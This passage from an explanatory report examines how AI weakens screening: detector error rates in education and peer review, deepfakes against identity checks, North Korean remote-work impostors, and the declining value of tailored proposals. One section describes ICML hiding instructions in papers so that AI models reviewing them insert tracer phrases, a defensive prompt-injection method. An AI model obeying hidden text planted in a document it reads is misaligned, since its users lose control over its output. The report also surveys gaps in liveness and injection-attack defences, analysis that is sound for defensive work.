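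| Study | Edited text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Almost AI, Almost Human* | Human text with extremely minor edits | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2013–15 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts from 2023–25 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Saha and colleagues | Peer reviews | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Part of the gap arises because the studies defined a flag differently. Saha and colleagues counted only reviews that a detector labelled as AI, not "mixed", while Karr and colleagues counted every score of at least 0.5. The amount of editing also differed. Karr and colleagues did not limit the model to correcting grammar, so some of its "light" edits may have changed a great deal.

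Flagging a polished essay is a false positive only if the university allows polishing with AI, and a detector score does not show whose ideas the essay contains. Students who want to hide AI use may face less risk than those who openly use it for polishing. Both commercial detectors in Karr's study missed nearly all the AI text that rewriting software had altered. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas tested different software and found that Pangram still caught most of the altered text, while GPTZero missed about half.

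The two detectors flagged none of the unedited abstracts from 2013–15 but 14.9% and 8.9% of those from 2023–25. Pangram flagged 2.1% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues connect high scores with long words and academic vocabulary. But neither detector flagged any of the older theology abstracts, so recent authors' use of AI plausibly explains at least some of the difference. Nobody recorded how the recent abstracts were written, so the false positive rate for current work is unknown.

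### Errors against non-native writers

The best-known evidence of unfairness dates from 2023, when Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% on average. A likely reason is that second-language writers tend to use a narrower vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. Goldbach still cites the figure in 2026, but the sample was small and the detectors are now old.

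Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used a much larger collection of 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. They tested 13 publicly available detectors on the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The four detectors that relied on simple word statistics flagged almost everything, while several that compare probabilities in more complex ways flagged less than 1%.

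Professional editing raised one detector's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered another's from 16.7% to 7.6%, although the author and the content stayed the same. A student who hires an editor may therefore become more or less likely to face an accusation, depending on which detector the university uses.

The study included no native writers for comparison and none of the three main commercial products. It therefore shows that detectors can avoid severe errors against non-native writers, but not that the products universities buy do so. To find out, a university would have to test its detector on work its students wrote before 2022.

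### How a small error rate produces many false accusations

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones will flag 95 AI essays and 99 human-written ones, so more than half of the accused students are innocent. If AI had written 1,000 of the essays, the same detector would flag 950 AI essays and 90 human-written ones, and only about 9% of the accusations would be wrong.

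A university cannot tell from the number of flags alone which of these situations it is in. Reducing the false positive rate helps most. At Pangram's rate on scientific abstracts, 1 in 5,000, the first example would produce about two false accusations, but that rate may not hold for student essays.

The risk also adds up for each student. If errors are independent, someone who submits 40 assignments during a degree, each with a 1% chance of a false flag, has about a one-in-three chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If a detector instead reacts to a person's usual style, the same few students will receive most of the false flags.

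Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) reports that Washington State University cancelled its detection contract in February after estimating that the detector had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of the nearly 150,000 assignments it checked in one term. That estimate assumes a false positive rate of 1% and is not a count of proven mistakes. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector had supplied the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but a score alone was not enough to establish it.

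Owners can raise the false positive rate without switching detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on real admissions essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as AI. They could not measure how many AI essays the detectors missed because, as with ordinary exams, nobody knew which later applicants had used AI. Complaints may reveal false accusations but not missed AI essays, since students whose AI essays pass have no reason to complain.

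### Papers and peer review

In academic publishing, researchers can use AI both to write papers and to review them. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) brings together 230 publications and institutional records on the subject. It treats detectors as useful for deciding what to examine more closely, but as much weaker evidence of how someone produced a text.

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required papers in its 2026 position-paper track to be substantially human-written. The organisers checked 969 submissions with Pangram, an AI-text detector that divides a paper into windows and reports the share it flags (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram flagged every window in 28.2% of the papers when it used its usual windows of 250 to 350 words, but in only 2.2% when it used windows of about 100 words. Shorter windows make it less likely that a few AI sentences will cause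 a long passage to be flagged, but they also miss more AI text. In a test on ten papers written by ChatGPT, Pangram with the shorter windows did not flag any paper in full.

The organisers used the shorter windows and rejected 178 papers (18.4% of the total), 77 of them on the score alone. For the others, they also considered evidence such as a false or missing declaration about AI use. They said they would reject another 123 papers unless their authors proved substantial human work.

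Nobody has an independent record of how these authors wrote their papers, so the share of mistaken rejections is unknown. Saha and colleagues point out that if errors in different windows were independent, the detector would be unlikely to flag more than half the windows in a paper its authors had only polished. But an author's style could cause the same error throughout a paper.

Reviews are harder to judge because they are short and many conferences allow reviewers to polish them with AI. In Saha's tests, Pangram caught 98.3% of fully AI-generated reviews and GPTZero caught 95.8%, but they also labelled roughly 3% of polished reviews as AI. NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If every reviewer had used AI for permitted polishing, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

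The same errors affect estimates of how common AI reviews are. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) covers an analysis by Pangram's maker, which classified 21% of reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated. Saha and colleagues argue that this figure probably includes reviews that people partly wrote. Polishing alone cannot explain it, because a 3% error rate would add at most about three percentage points. Reviews in which AI expanded a person's notes could account for more. ICLR responded that it would reject papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it.

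Another AI conference, ICML, used hidden instructions instead of general detectors to find reviews produced with AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid text in each paper telling an AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then checked every match. The method identified 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by those reviewers. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews.

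This evidence is much stronger than a detector score because it tests specifically whether a reviewer gave the paper to an AI and used its answer. The organisers acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless cases. The 1% is therefore a minimum for this group of reviewers, and doesn't conflict with the higher estimate for ICLR, where the rules and the method were different.

Wang and colleagues conclude that safeguards reduce risk and work but also move them between people. At ICML, staff had to inspect every match, and the editors handling affected papers had to find replacement reviewers. Sending unpublished papers to a detection company creates a confidentiality risk, so NeurIPS had Pangram's maker agree to keep no data. Limits on how many papers an author may submit reduce the workload without requiring anyone to identify AI text, but they also restrict people who wrote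 every paper themselves.

NeurIPS moved much of the work to authors. Those who could appeal had to provide a version history, identify the draft that existed before they used AI, and show that later edits had added no new substance. The organisers expect such records to become standard and argue that the research community should not have to bear the burden of distinguishing responsible AI users from everyone else. An author who had used no AI would need similar records to contest a false flag. There was no ordinary right of appeal for the 178 papers rejected outright.

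## Identity checks and video interviews

An identity check has to establish which person is at the other end of a connection, whereas an AI-text detector estimates whether a person wrote something. Banks and other financial firms run identity checks because "know your customer" (KYC) rules require them to establish who their clients are, which makes it harder to launder money or borrow in someone else's name. Zyphe, a company that sells such checks, cites the international standard behind them in its blog post *Deepfake identity fraud now taints one in every 100 failed checks*. The standard, set by the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, calls for identification from reliable, independent documents or data.

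### What a remote check assumes

Customers once took a passport to a branch, but many firms now let them open an account from home. According to the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), remote checks commonly involve validating an official document and then comparing it with a live image of the customer's face. Many firms add a liveness test, which checks whether a living person is present. In some countries, the customer may also have a video call with an employee who inspects the face and the document.

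| Step | What the firm sees | What it assumes a human impostor cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Document image | A photo of a passport, identity card or driving licence | Obtain or forge a convincing document |
| Selfie match | A face that matches the document | Look like the document's owner |
| Liveness test | A face that moves naturally, sometimes in response to prompts | Make a photo, recording or mask behave like a living person |
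| Video call | Someone who shows a document and answers questions | Keep up the impersonation while an officer watches and reacts |

Each step covers a weakness in the one before. The selfie match guards against a thief who has a stolen passport but not the owner's face. The liveness test guards against a thief who holds up a photo of the owner, because a photo can't turn its head when asked. Software that generates a moving face weakens both checks, so a firm that uses both may have less protection than it thinks.

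Firms can also check records that do not depend on what the customer looks like. The identity check guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require providers to confirm that the applicant is not listed as dead. They also recommend checking whether the applicant's phone number has recently moved to a new user or device.

All the visual steps have a gap unrelated to AI. If the real owner of a document completes the check on someone else's behalf, the face and the document are both genuine, so a check of that one session has nothing false to detect. Veriff, a company that sells identity checks, describes owners who sell their identities and others who act under pressure from criminals.

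The owner may also hand over the account later, like the store manager who started a survey himself and let an agent finish it. Veriff examined suspicious repeat checks on existing ride-hailing and delivery drivers and found that in about one in five, the face did not match the person who had signed up. The original check may have been correct, but it could not establish who would be driving months later.

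### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, an impostor shows the camera a fake, such as a photo or a mask. In an injection attack, an impostor feeds false images or video into the system, bypassing the camera.

Different testing standards cover presentation attacks and injection attacks. ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* explains that ISO/IEC 30107-3 has long been the benchmark for presentation attacks, and that Europe introduced CEN/TS 18099 because there was no equivalent for injection attacks. According to SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the 2026 edition of the European document explicitly excludes presentation attacks.

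A liveness test can therefore meet an international standard that covers only masks, photos and screens without ever being tested against injected video. A supplier may truthfully tell a bank that the test meets the standard, but if an injected video then gets through, the bank's records will show a successful check.

The European specification also requires laboratories to test whether a product accepts legitimate users. The bot-detection sellers' tests of their own products do not include this result.

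An international standard for injection attacks, ISO/IEC 25456, is still in development. According to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts are discussing a minimum list of attack methods that all evaluators would recognise. Without a shared list, two laboratories could test against different attacks, and a buyer would struggle to compare the results.

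The latest revision of NIST's guidelines adds requirements for detecting injection attacks. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has turned the guidelines into criteria that an assessor can check.

### What face-swapping tools can do

The World Economic Forum study usefully surveys the available technology, but it did not measure how often a fake face passes a check. Its researchers collected tools discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media between July 2024 and April 2025. They evaluated 17 tools that swap one face for another and eight that feed false video into a system.

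For the face-swapping tools, they relied entirely on the developers' websites and documentation.

| Feature that the researchers identified | Face-swapping tools (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Swaps faces in real time | 5 |
| Swaps faces in real time and can send the result into a live check | 3 |
| Preserves subtle facial expressions | 6 |
| Has improved blending or copes better with poor light | 2 |
| Clones voices | 0 |

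Most of the 17 tools were not built for fraud. About 11 were for entertainment, social media or other creative uses, and four were for professional work such as visual effects. The researchers considered the risk highest when a tool worked in real time, could reach the verification system and reproduced expressions well, but few tools did all three.

Most of the eight video-feeding tools struggled with timing when a check asked for an unpredictable movement, and the tools generally failed against modern verification software that checks its own integrity. The researchers concluded that most seemed unable to defeat modern KYC systems reliably. They describe this part of the work as high-level observation and "aggregated testing", give no number of attempts or pass rate, and did not test the tools fully against every commercial product.

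The Forum's executive summary is more alarming, stating that some tools "already deliver real-time, high-fidelity impersonation" capable of undermining digital KYC. That may be true, but a developer's documentation is poor evidence for it. The study could have overestimated tools sold to criminals, whose sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and underestimated entertainment apps, whose makers have no reason to find out whether the apps would fool a bank.

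The tools also date from April 2025, which is old for this field. In January 2026 the Forum predicted that face swaps would become more realistic and attacks on live checks more common over the next 12 to 15 months. A bank therefore cannot judge from these tools' weaknesses what its check will stop at the end of 2026.

This is a particular problem for liveness tests that detect fakes by their late or out-of-step responses. Like a CAPTCHA, such a test relies on a limit of machines, in this case the slowness of current software, and a bank may not notice when software becomes fast enough to pass. The Forum recommends unpredictable prompts and changes in lighting, along with regular authorised exercises against new tools.

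The study concerns criminals who choose a victim, prepare the material and operate the tools. It does not evaluate AI agents that do all of this autonomously.

### Whether people can recognise a fake

Some firms send doubtful cases to an employee, who may not be much better at spotting fakes. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment published in *Scientific Reports* on AI-generated copies of real people's voices. Participants recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, and they judged the copy and the original to be the same person about 80% of the time.

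The 80% figure is more worrying for identity checks, because an officer who knows a customer's voice could easily accept a copy of it. The 60% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often listeners mistook real voices for AI.

Security Management concludes from deepfake videos and images that human review is no longer reliable. The voice experiment supports only part of that conclusion, since an officer on a video call can also see a face, inspect a document and ask questions. But an officer who handles ordinary customers all day may not be looking for fakes, unlike someone who has been asked to identify them. An experiment with working officers and a realistic mix of real and fake customers would be far more informative.

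LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) also warns that deepfakes are hard to spot by eye. The company says a physical forgery tends to have one major fault, while a deepfake has several small ones. This explanation is plausible, but the company sells software that finds such faults and cites no experiment with human reviewers.

A fake video call can also fool people when the face is real. In November 2026, the FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* described a scheme in which hackers played recordings of earlier victims during fake video meetings. The targets thought they were meeting people they knew. The FBI attributes the theft of more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months to the scheme, and seized more than 900 of the recordings.

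These were business meetings, not KYC calls, and the FBI does not give the share of targets who became suspicious. But the recordings showed real faces, so software that looked only for synthetic ones could have found nothing wrong.

### What the industry's figures count

Companies that sell identity checks publish most of the available fraud figures. The figures cover only detected fraud, and they differ in what they count.

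| Company | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | 1 in 100 | Failed checks that involved a deepfake document, image or video |
| LexisNexis Risk Solutions | 1 in 11 in 2025 | New account creations that were fraud attacks |
| Veriff, 2026 report | 4.18% in 2025 | Verification attempts that Veriff considered fraudulent |
| Veriff, 2027 report | 3.8% in 2025 and 3.7% in 2026 | Verification attempts that Veriff flagged as potentially fraudulent |
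| Sumsub | 2.2% in 2025 | Sumsub's overall fraud rate |

The first figure means that 1 in 100 failed identity checks involved a deepfake, not 1 in 100 of all checks. If 5% of checks failed, that would be 1 in 2,000 checks overall. LexisNexis does not give the failure rate or sample size in its announcement, or explain how it identified the deepfakes. It reports that attacks rose by 180% in a year, nearly tripling, but its head of fraud and identity describes AI-generated attacks as "practically doubling" each year. The two statements may refer to different attacks or periods.

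Veriff's 2026 report put the share of fraudulent attempts in 2025 at 4.18%. Its next report gives 3.8% for the same year without explaining the difference, which may come from a change in method. Comparing the old report's 4.18% with the new report's 3.7% would therefore exaggerate any fall in fraud.

Fintech News Switzerland describes Veriff's rate of 4.18% and Sumsub's 2.2% as broadly consistent, although Veriff's is nearly twice as high. Differences between their customers may explain much of the gap, since Veriff's rate reached 19.2% among online marketplaces in 2025.

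Regulation can also change the figures. BetaNews' *One in 25 digital identity checks flagged as fraudulent* reports that Veriff's fraud rate for the EU and UK rose from 4.29% in 2024 to 9.77% in 2025. Ira Bondar-Mucci, who leads Veriff's fraud platform, said that more organisations now had to check their customers, so the rise did not show that Europeans had become twice as dishonest. In its next report, Veriff gives rates of 5.1% for Europe and 3.7% for the UK, and attributes regional differences mainly to its mix of customers and sample sizes.

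Veriff counts attempts rather than people, so one persistent fraudster can appear many times. It found that 55% of fraud rejections were followed by another attempt with the same document within 90 days. In one case, fraudsters used variations of a single real document in 94 attempts at the same company. Veriff acknowledges that a document that is used again may belong to a genuine customer it rejected by mistake, or to a victim of identity theft.

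Most of the fraud Veriff detects does not depend on AI. In its 2026 report, the company classified more than 85% of fraudulent attempts as impersonation and described AI-powered fraud as a small but fast-growing fraction. Bondar-Mucci told BetaNews that old-fashioned forgery and presentation attacks still caused most of the damage.

The rise of nearly 500% in Security Management's headline is a projection by Shufti, another seller of identity checks, which expects deepfake identity fraud to grow by 495% in 2026. Document deepfakes made up 11.9% of Shufti's deepfake cases in 2025, and the company expects them to increase by 3,892%. They therefore account for about 463 of the projected 495 percentage points (0.119 × 3,892).

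Entirely synthetic faces made up another 42.3% of cases, and their projected 73% rise would add about 31 percentage points to overall growth. That leaves almost no growth for manipulated live video and face swaps combined, the categories most relevant to a liveness test. The forecast is therefore mainly about fake documents, although "deepfake" suggests a moving face. Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026), a separate analysis, also uses only requests that the company declined after confirming fraud.

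Veriff cites a 2026 UK government survey in which almost 40% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had got past an online age check. Because the figure is self-reported, it includes successes that no website detected. However, it covers much weaker checks than KYC, and some of the young people only gave a false date of birth. One in 15 had used altered images or a disguise to look older.

None of these figures measures how often AI agents pass identity checks. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026) links agents to an 8% rise in fraud attacks, using data from 116 billion online transactions. Veriff describes malicious agents that fill in applications and adjust after a rejection, but it warns against treating growth in agent traffic as growth in fraud. Most of the available evidence on false faces and documents concerns people who use AI tools.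 Nobody has publicly measured how often an agent could complete a full KYC check on its own.

### Impostors in remote jobs

Employers who hire remotely often rely on a video interview to check both an applicant's knowledge and their identity. Fluent answers suggest that the applicant has the necessary knowledge, and a face that matches the application suggests that they are who they claim to be. However, an applicant can read out answers from an AI model, and a stand-in can undermine the identity check without using AI.

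The best-documented impostors are North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of them and estimates that the government receives 85% to 90% of the revenue they generate.

US court cases give some idea of the scale. The Justice Department said one scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. In June 2025 the department announced actions across 16 states, including the seizure of about 200 computers. In other cases, five people pleaded guilty, and some of them had helped North Koreans get jobs by providing their own identities or false or stolen ones.

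In October 2026 US authorities charged 14 more people. Prosecutors allege that the group held jobs at more than 70 companies between 2019 and 2025 and collected about $3 million in pay (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). That averages roughly $43,000 per company, so many of the jobs may have been short or part-time. These totals can't be used to calculate a pass rate because they leave out failed applications and interviews.

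According to the FBI, the North Korean workers rely heavily on other people to get hired. Some Americans accept payment to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify a false identity or provide fingerprints. Others keep an employer's laptop at home so that the worker appears to be in the United States. The FBI says the workers increasingly use such helpers because companies and police have become better at detecting them.

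The human limit behind the interview still holds in these cases. The North Korean worker cannot change their face, so they pay someone who looks more convincing to appear instead. A detector for synthetic video would not help the employer, because the person on screen is a real American.

AI does play a part, though the published accounts give little idea of how large. In July 2026 the United States and ten allies warned that North Korean IT workers were using AI tools to further obscure their identities (*US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers*, The Straits Times, 2026). Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, describes a group that used AI in job interviews. All of these cases involve people using AI to get work, rather than an autonomous agent attending an interview and being hired.

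### How the impostors came to light

Official accounts give more detail about the discovery of networks than about when any one employer became suspicious. In September 2026 the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 Texas homes known or suspected to be hosting laptops for North Korean workers. The Justice Department (2026) reports that the wider operation seized about 187 devices. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company that looks for these workers on its customers' networks, helped the investigators. In the case Mascellino reports, the security company Nisos infiltrated the group.

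Most of the warning signs in the FBI's guidance appear only after a company has hired someone. They include remote control of a work laptop, downloads unrelated to the job, and unusually frequent changes of bank account or address. CrowdStrike found workers reusing the same disguised device across several jobs, a pattern an interviewer at one company could not see.

Spence's employer corrects hiring mistakes by observing output on the job, but output does not expose this kind of fraud. A capable programmer can produce satisfactory code under a false name, and a manager who sees finished tasks has little reason to question the interview. The FBI reports that some of the North Korean workers subcontract their work to freelancers, usually in South Asia or West Africa, for a fraction of the salary.

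Employers can discover the failure when the job ends badly. Otto reports that some workers have threatened former managers after being fired, or demanded money in exchange for stolen data. An impostor who does the job and leaves quietly may never appear in the employer's records as a fraud.

The FBI advises companies to combine several signs and keep verifying identity throughout employment, because any one sign can have an innocent explanation. It warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives. Filtering applicants by names associated with the scheme is especially unfair, since many of those names belong to people whose identities the workers stole.

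## Applications and submissions filtered by effort

Employers usually choose whom to interview from written applications, and editors, conference organisers and grant committees choose in much the same way. They have all relied on effort as a screen, though few of them would call it one. A tailored cover letter, a proposal or a paper took time to write, so people seldom sent one unless they were serious.

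Most of the evidence on this screen concerns AI-assisted people. Much less is known about agents that find openings and apply on their own.

### When a letter separates applicants

A tailored letter can work like the degree in Spence's model. Suppose the letter is worth $20 to any applicant because it improves their chance of getting the job. A programmer who understands the job can write the letter in $10 worth of time. One who doesn't must research it first and spends $30 worth of time in total, so only the first programmer gains by writing.

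Now suppose AI cuts these costs to 20 cents and 60 cents. The letter still costs the second programmer three times as much, but both costs are far below $20, so both programmers send one. If the employer realises this and stops favouring tailored letters, the first programmer loses an advantage that used to be deserved.

When letters are cheap, people also apply who otherwise would not have. Someone with a 1% chance of getting a job worth $200 expects to gain $2, so applying is worthwhile if the letter costs 60 cents but not if it costs $10. The employer will notice the extra applications immediately, but may not notice that each letter has become less informative.

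### What happened on a freelance platform

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured both effects on Freelancer.com, where workers around the world compete for short jobs. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application contains a short written proposal and a price. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes the proposal with one click, and employers cannot see who has used it.

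To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score each proposal on nine questions. Five asked whether the proposal engaged with the particular job, for example by showing that the worker had read the details. The other four covered general qualities, such as clear English and relevant experience. The five job-specific questions counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same worker scored zero on them. The final score ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model disagreed with human readers no more than the readers disagreed with each other.

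Effort was measured as the time between a worker first opening the job post and applying. About 27% of applications had a missing, negative or implausibly short time, probably because some workers fetched job posts with software. This does not show that AI agents were applying.

Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on an application, but proposals that took longer were more tailored, even among those by the same worker. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers could not see how long a worker had spent, but they could roughly judge it from the tailoring.

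| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average applications the employer probably considered | 12 | 17 |
| Average tailoring score (0–18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The later figures for tailoring and its value come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024. The last row shows the price cut that would improve a worker's chance of being hired as much as the extra tailoring would. This value fell by 42%. The scores had also become more spread out, so a standard deviation represented a larger difference in tailoring. The effect on hiring of each point on the scale fell by almost two-thirds.

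Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but tailoring no longer helped them predict who would do the job well. Before ChatGPT, each extra point of tailoring was associated with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of five-star completion. Afterwards, Galdin and Silbert found no relationship, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out one as strong as before. Among proposals written with the platform's tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

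The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted success after ChatGPT was released. The platform's record of that time is therefore more informative than the proposal itself, although it might lose its value if workers knew that employers were using it.

### What the model predicts for hiring

Other things on the platform also changed between 2021 and 2024, so comparing the two periods cannot isolate the effect of weaker signals on hiring. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market. In the model, workers differ in their ability and their cost of doing a job, and each chooses a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. They then simulated the same market with proposals that revealed nothing about ability.

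In that simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers have little else to judge ability by, since the characteristics they can see, such as reputation and country, explain only about 3% of its variation. They rely more on price, which tends to favour less able workers because abler ones usually have higher costs. The table shows the change in hiring by ability and cost.

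| | Lowest-cost fifth | Highest-cost fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −14.9% | −24.1% |
| Least able fifth | +13.8% | +38.6% |

These figures describe an extreme case, because the simulation removes all the information in proposals, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight. The model also estimates ability from workers' prices and effort instead of testing it directly.

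An employer in the simulated market would have little reason to suspect a problem. The share of jobs that end in a hire falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, and the average winning price falls by 5%. The lower prices roughly make up for hiring less able workers, so employers end up no worse off overall. Workers lose about 4% of their gains from the market, and the most able workers lose the most hires.

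The platform's real figures looked similarly healthy. After ChatGPT's release, the hiring rate was 97% of the earlier level and the job completion rate was 99%. Neither figure could show that employers were overlooking better applicants, because a platform has no record of how well someone would have done a job they did not get.

### When AI makes a pitch more informative

AI does not always make screening worse. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that its effect depends on whose writing it improves most. In their model, an evaluator tries to judge an applicant's expertise from the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter or business plan:

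**quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise**

The evaluator sees only the total. All applicants choose the same effort in the model's equilibrium, so effort does not distinguish them. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator could allow for that and judge applicants as accurately as before. A boost that varies for reasons unrelated to expertise acts like extra noise. A boost that mainly helps novices makes them look more like experts, while one that mainly helps experts can make them easier to recognise than without AI.

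The deciding quantity is the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more. Let V be the variance of expertise, B the variance of the boost, N the variance of the noise and C the covariance. The model implies that pitch quality explains this share of the variation in expertise:

**(V + C)² / (V · (V + B + 2C + N))**

Without AI, B and C are zero, so the share is V/(V + N). Cowgill and colleagues illustrate their model with V = 1, N = 1 and B = 2, which gives the following results.

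| Who gains more from AI | Covariance C | Variation in expertise that the pitch explains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | – | 50% |
| Novices | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither group | 0 | 25% |
| Experts | +1 | 67% |

With these values, AI improves screening only if the covariance is above about 0.62, so helping experts slightly more than novices is not enough. In theory, a strongly negative covariance can also improve screening, because evaluators could learn that the worst pitches come from experts. The researchers think this is less likely in practice, since AI would have to help novices greatly and either not help experts or make their pitches worse.

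To measure the effect, researchers ran experiments in 2023 with 343 applicants and 801 evaluators. Some applicants wrote job pitches for data science and management consulting, and others pitched new businesses in retail and education. Each applicant had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote for both, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it. Evaluators who knew the field estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in it. The researchers knew which writers did, so they could count the evaluators' mistakes.

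When applicants could use ChatGPT, evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%. The average rating of a pitch rose slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, and ratings varied less between pitches. Evaluators became worse at telling which writers had experience, although their average estimate that a writer had experience was 45% with or without ChatGPT. They were also willing to pay about $2 more for other evidence, such as a background check.

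The size of this effect depends on the measure. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be due to chance. The effect is clearer in the logarithm of the error and in how uncertain the evaluators were. Answering 50% every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, so these evaluators were drawing overconfident conclusions from the pitches even without AI.

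The researchers also told evaluators which pitches involved ChatGPT. Employers rarely know this, so they may make more mistakes than the evaluators did.

Across all applicants, the estimated covariance was −0.012 (p = 0.072), which suggests that ChatGPT helped novices slightly more. It was −0.034 for applicants from English-speaking countries and +0.056 for those from other countries. For applicants from other countries, evaluators' errors fell on one measure, but the result was less clear on another. The researchers suggest that, among people with limited English, experts know enough of the field's vocabulary to use ChatGPT well but novices do not. Pitches written without AI may not have shown what these experts knew.

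This benefit may not extend to every international market. Proposals on Freelancer.com still became less informative, even though India was by far the most common home country of its workers. The platform's tool draws on the job post and the worker's profile, so it may give a novice much of what an expert would otherwise have to add.

### Rising submissions

Publishers and conferences have had a much more visible problem. arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators check each submission. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, writes that there used to be an "easily discernible, practical limit" on how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it. AI has made that limit uncertain.

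| Where researchers submit | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 20,569 in September 2024 | 40,363 in September 2026 |
| STOC, a theoretical computer science conference | About 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |
| ICLR, an AI conference | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 |

arXiv's submissions in September 2026 also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that it then received a record 42,152 papers in October.

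That total is 4% higher than September's, but October has an extra day, and the daily average rose by only about 1%. One month is too short to show whether the cap slowed growth. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so a large collaboration can still post more than two papers a month. The cap also doesn't limit growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

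SocArXiv, a similar site for the social sciences, went further and stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Cohen (2026), its director, says the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage authors to find other outlets and give the site time to write a policy.

A flood of submissions can also lead to harsher screening. Times Higher Education's *Anger at ‘arbitrary’ conference rejections after submissions soar* (2026) reports complaints that ICLR had rejected papers unfairly. The conference said some culling was necessary after an influx of poorly written AI-generated work.

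A higher count does not show that the average paper has become worse. Boboris acknowledges that AI makes some parts of research faster and easier, so part of the growth may be sound work that would otherwise have taken longer. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of published science to its volunteers' available time, and that even rejected papers count towards the cap. The objection is reasonable because the cap treats a careful researcher who has become more productive the same as someone who posts weak papers in bulk.

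### Limits on papers and proof of understanding

STOC's organisers are trying to address both the number of submissions and the loss of information. The programme committee's explanation of the 2027 rules says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. A correct proof used to be good evidence that its authors understood the subject. The committee worries about talks where authors cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

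Each author may appear on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, partly so that authors will stand behind their work and not rush in unfinished drafts. According to STOC's call for papers, authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video for every paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. AI may help with slides and organisation, but an author must give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. A paper without a video by 16 November counted as withdrawn.

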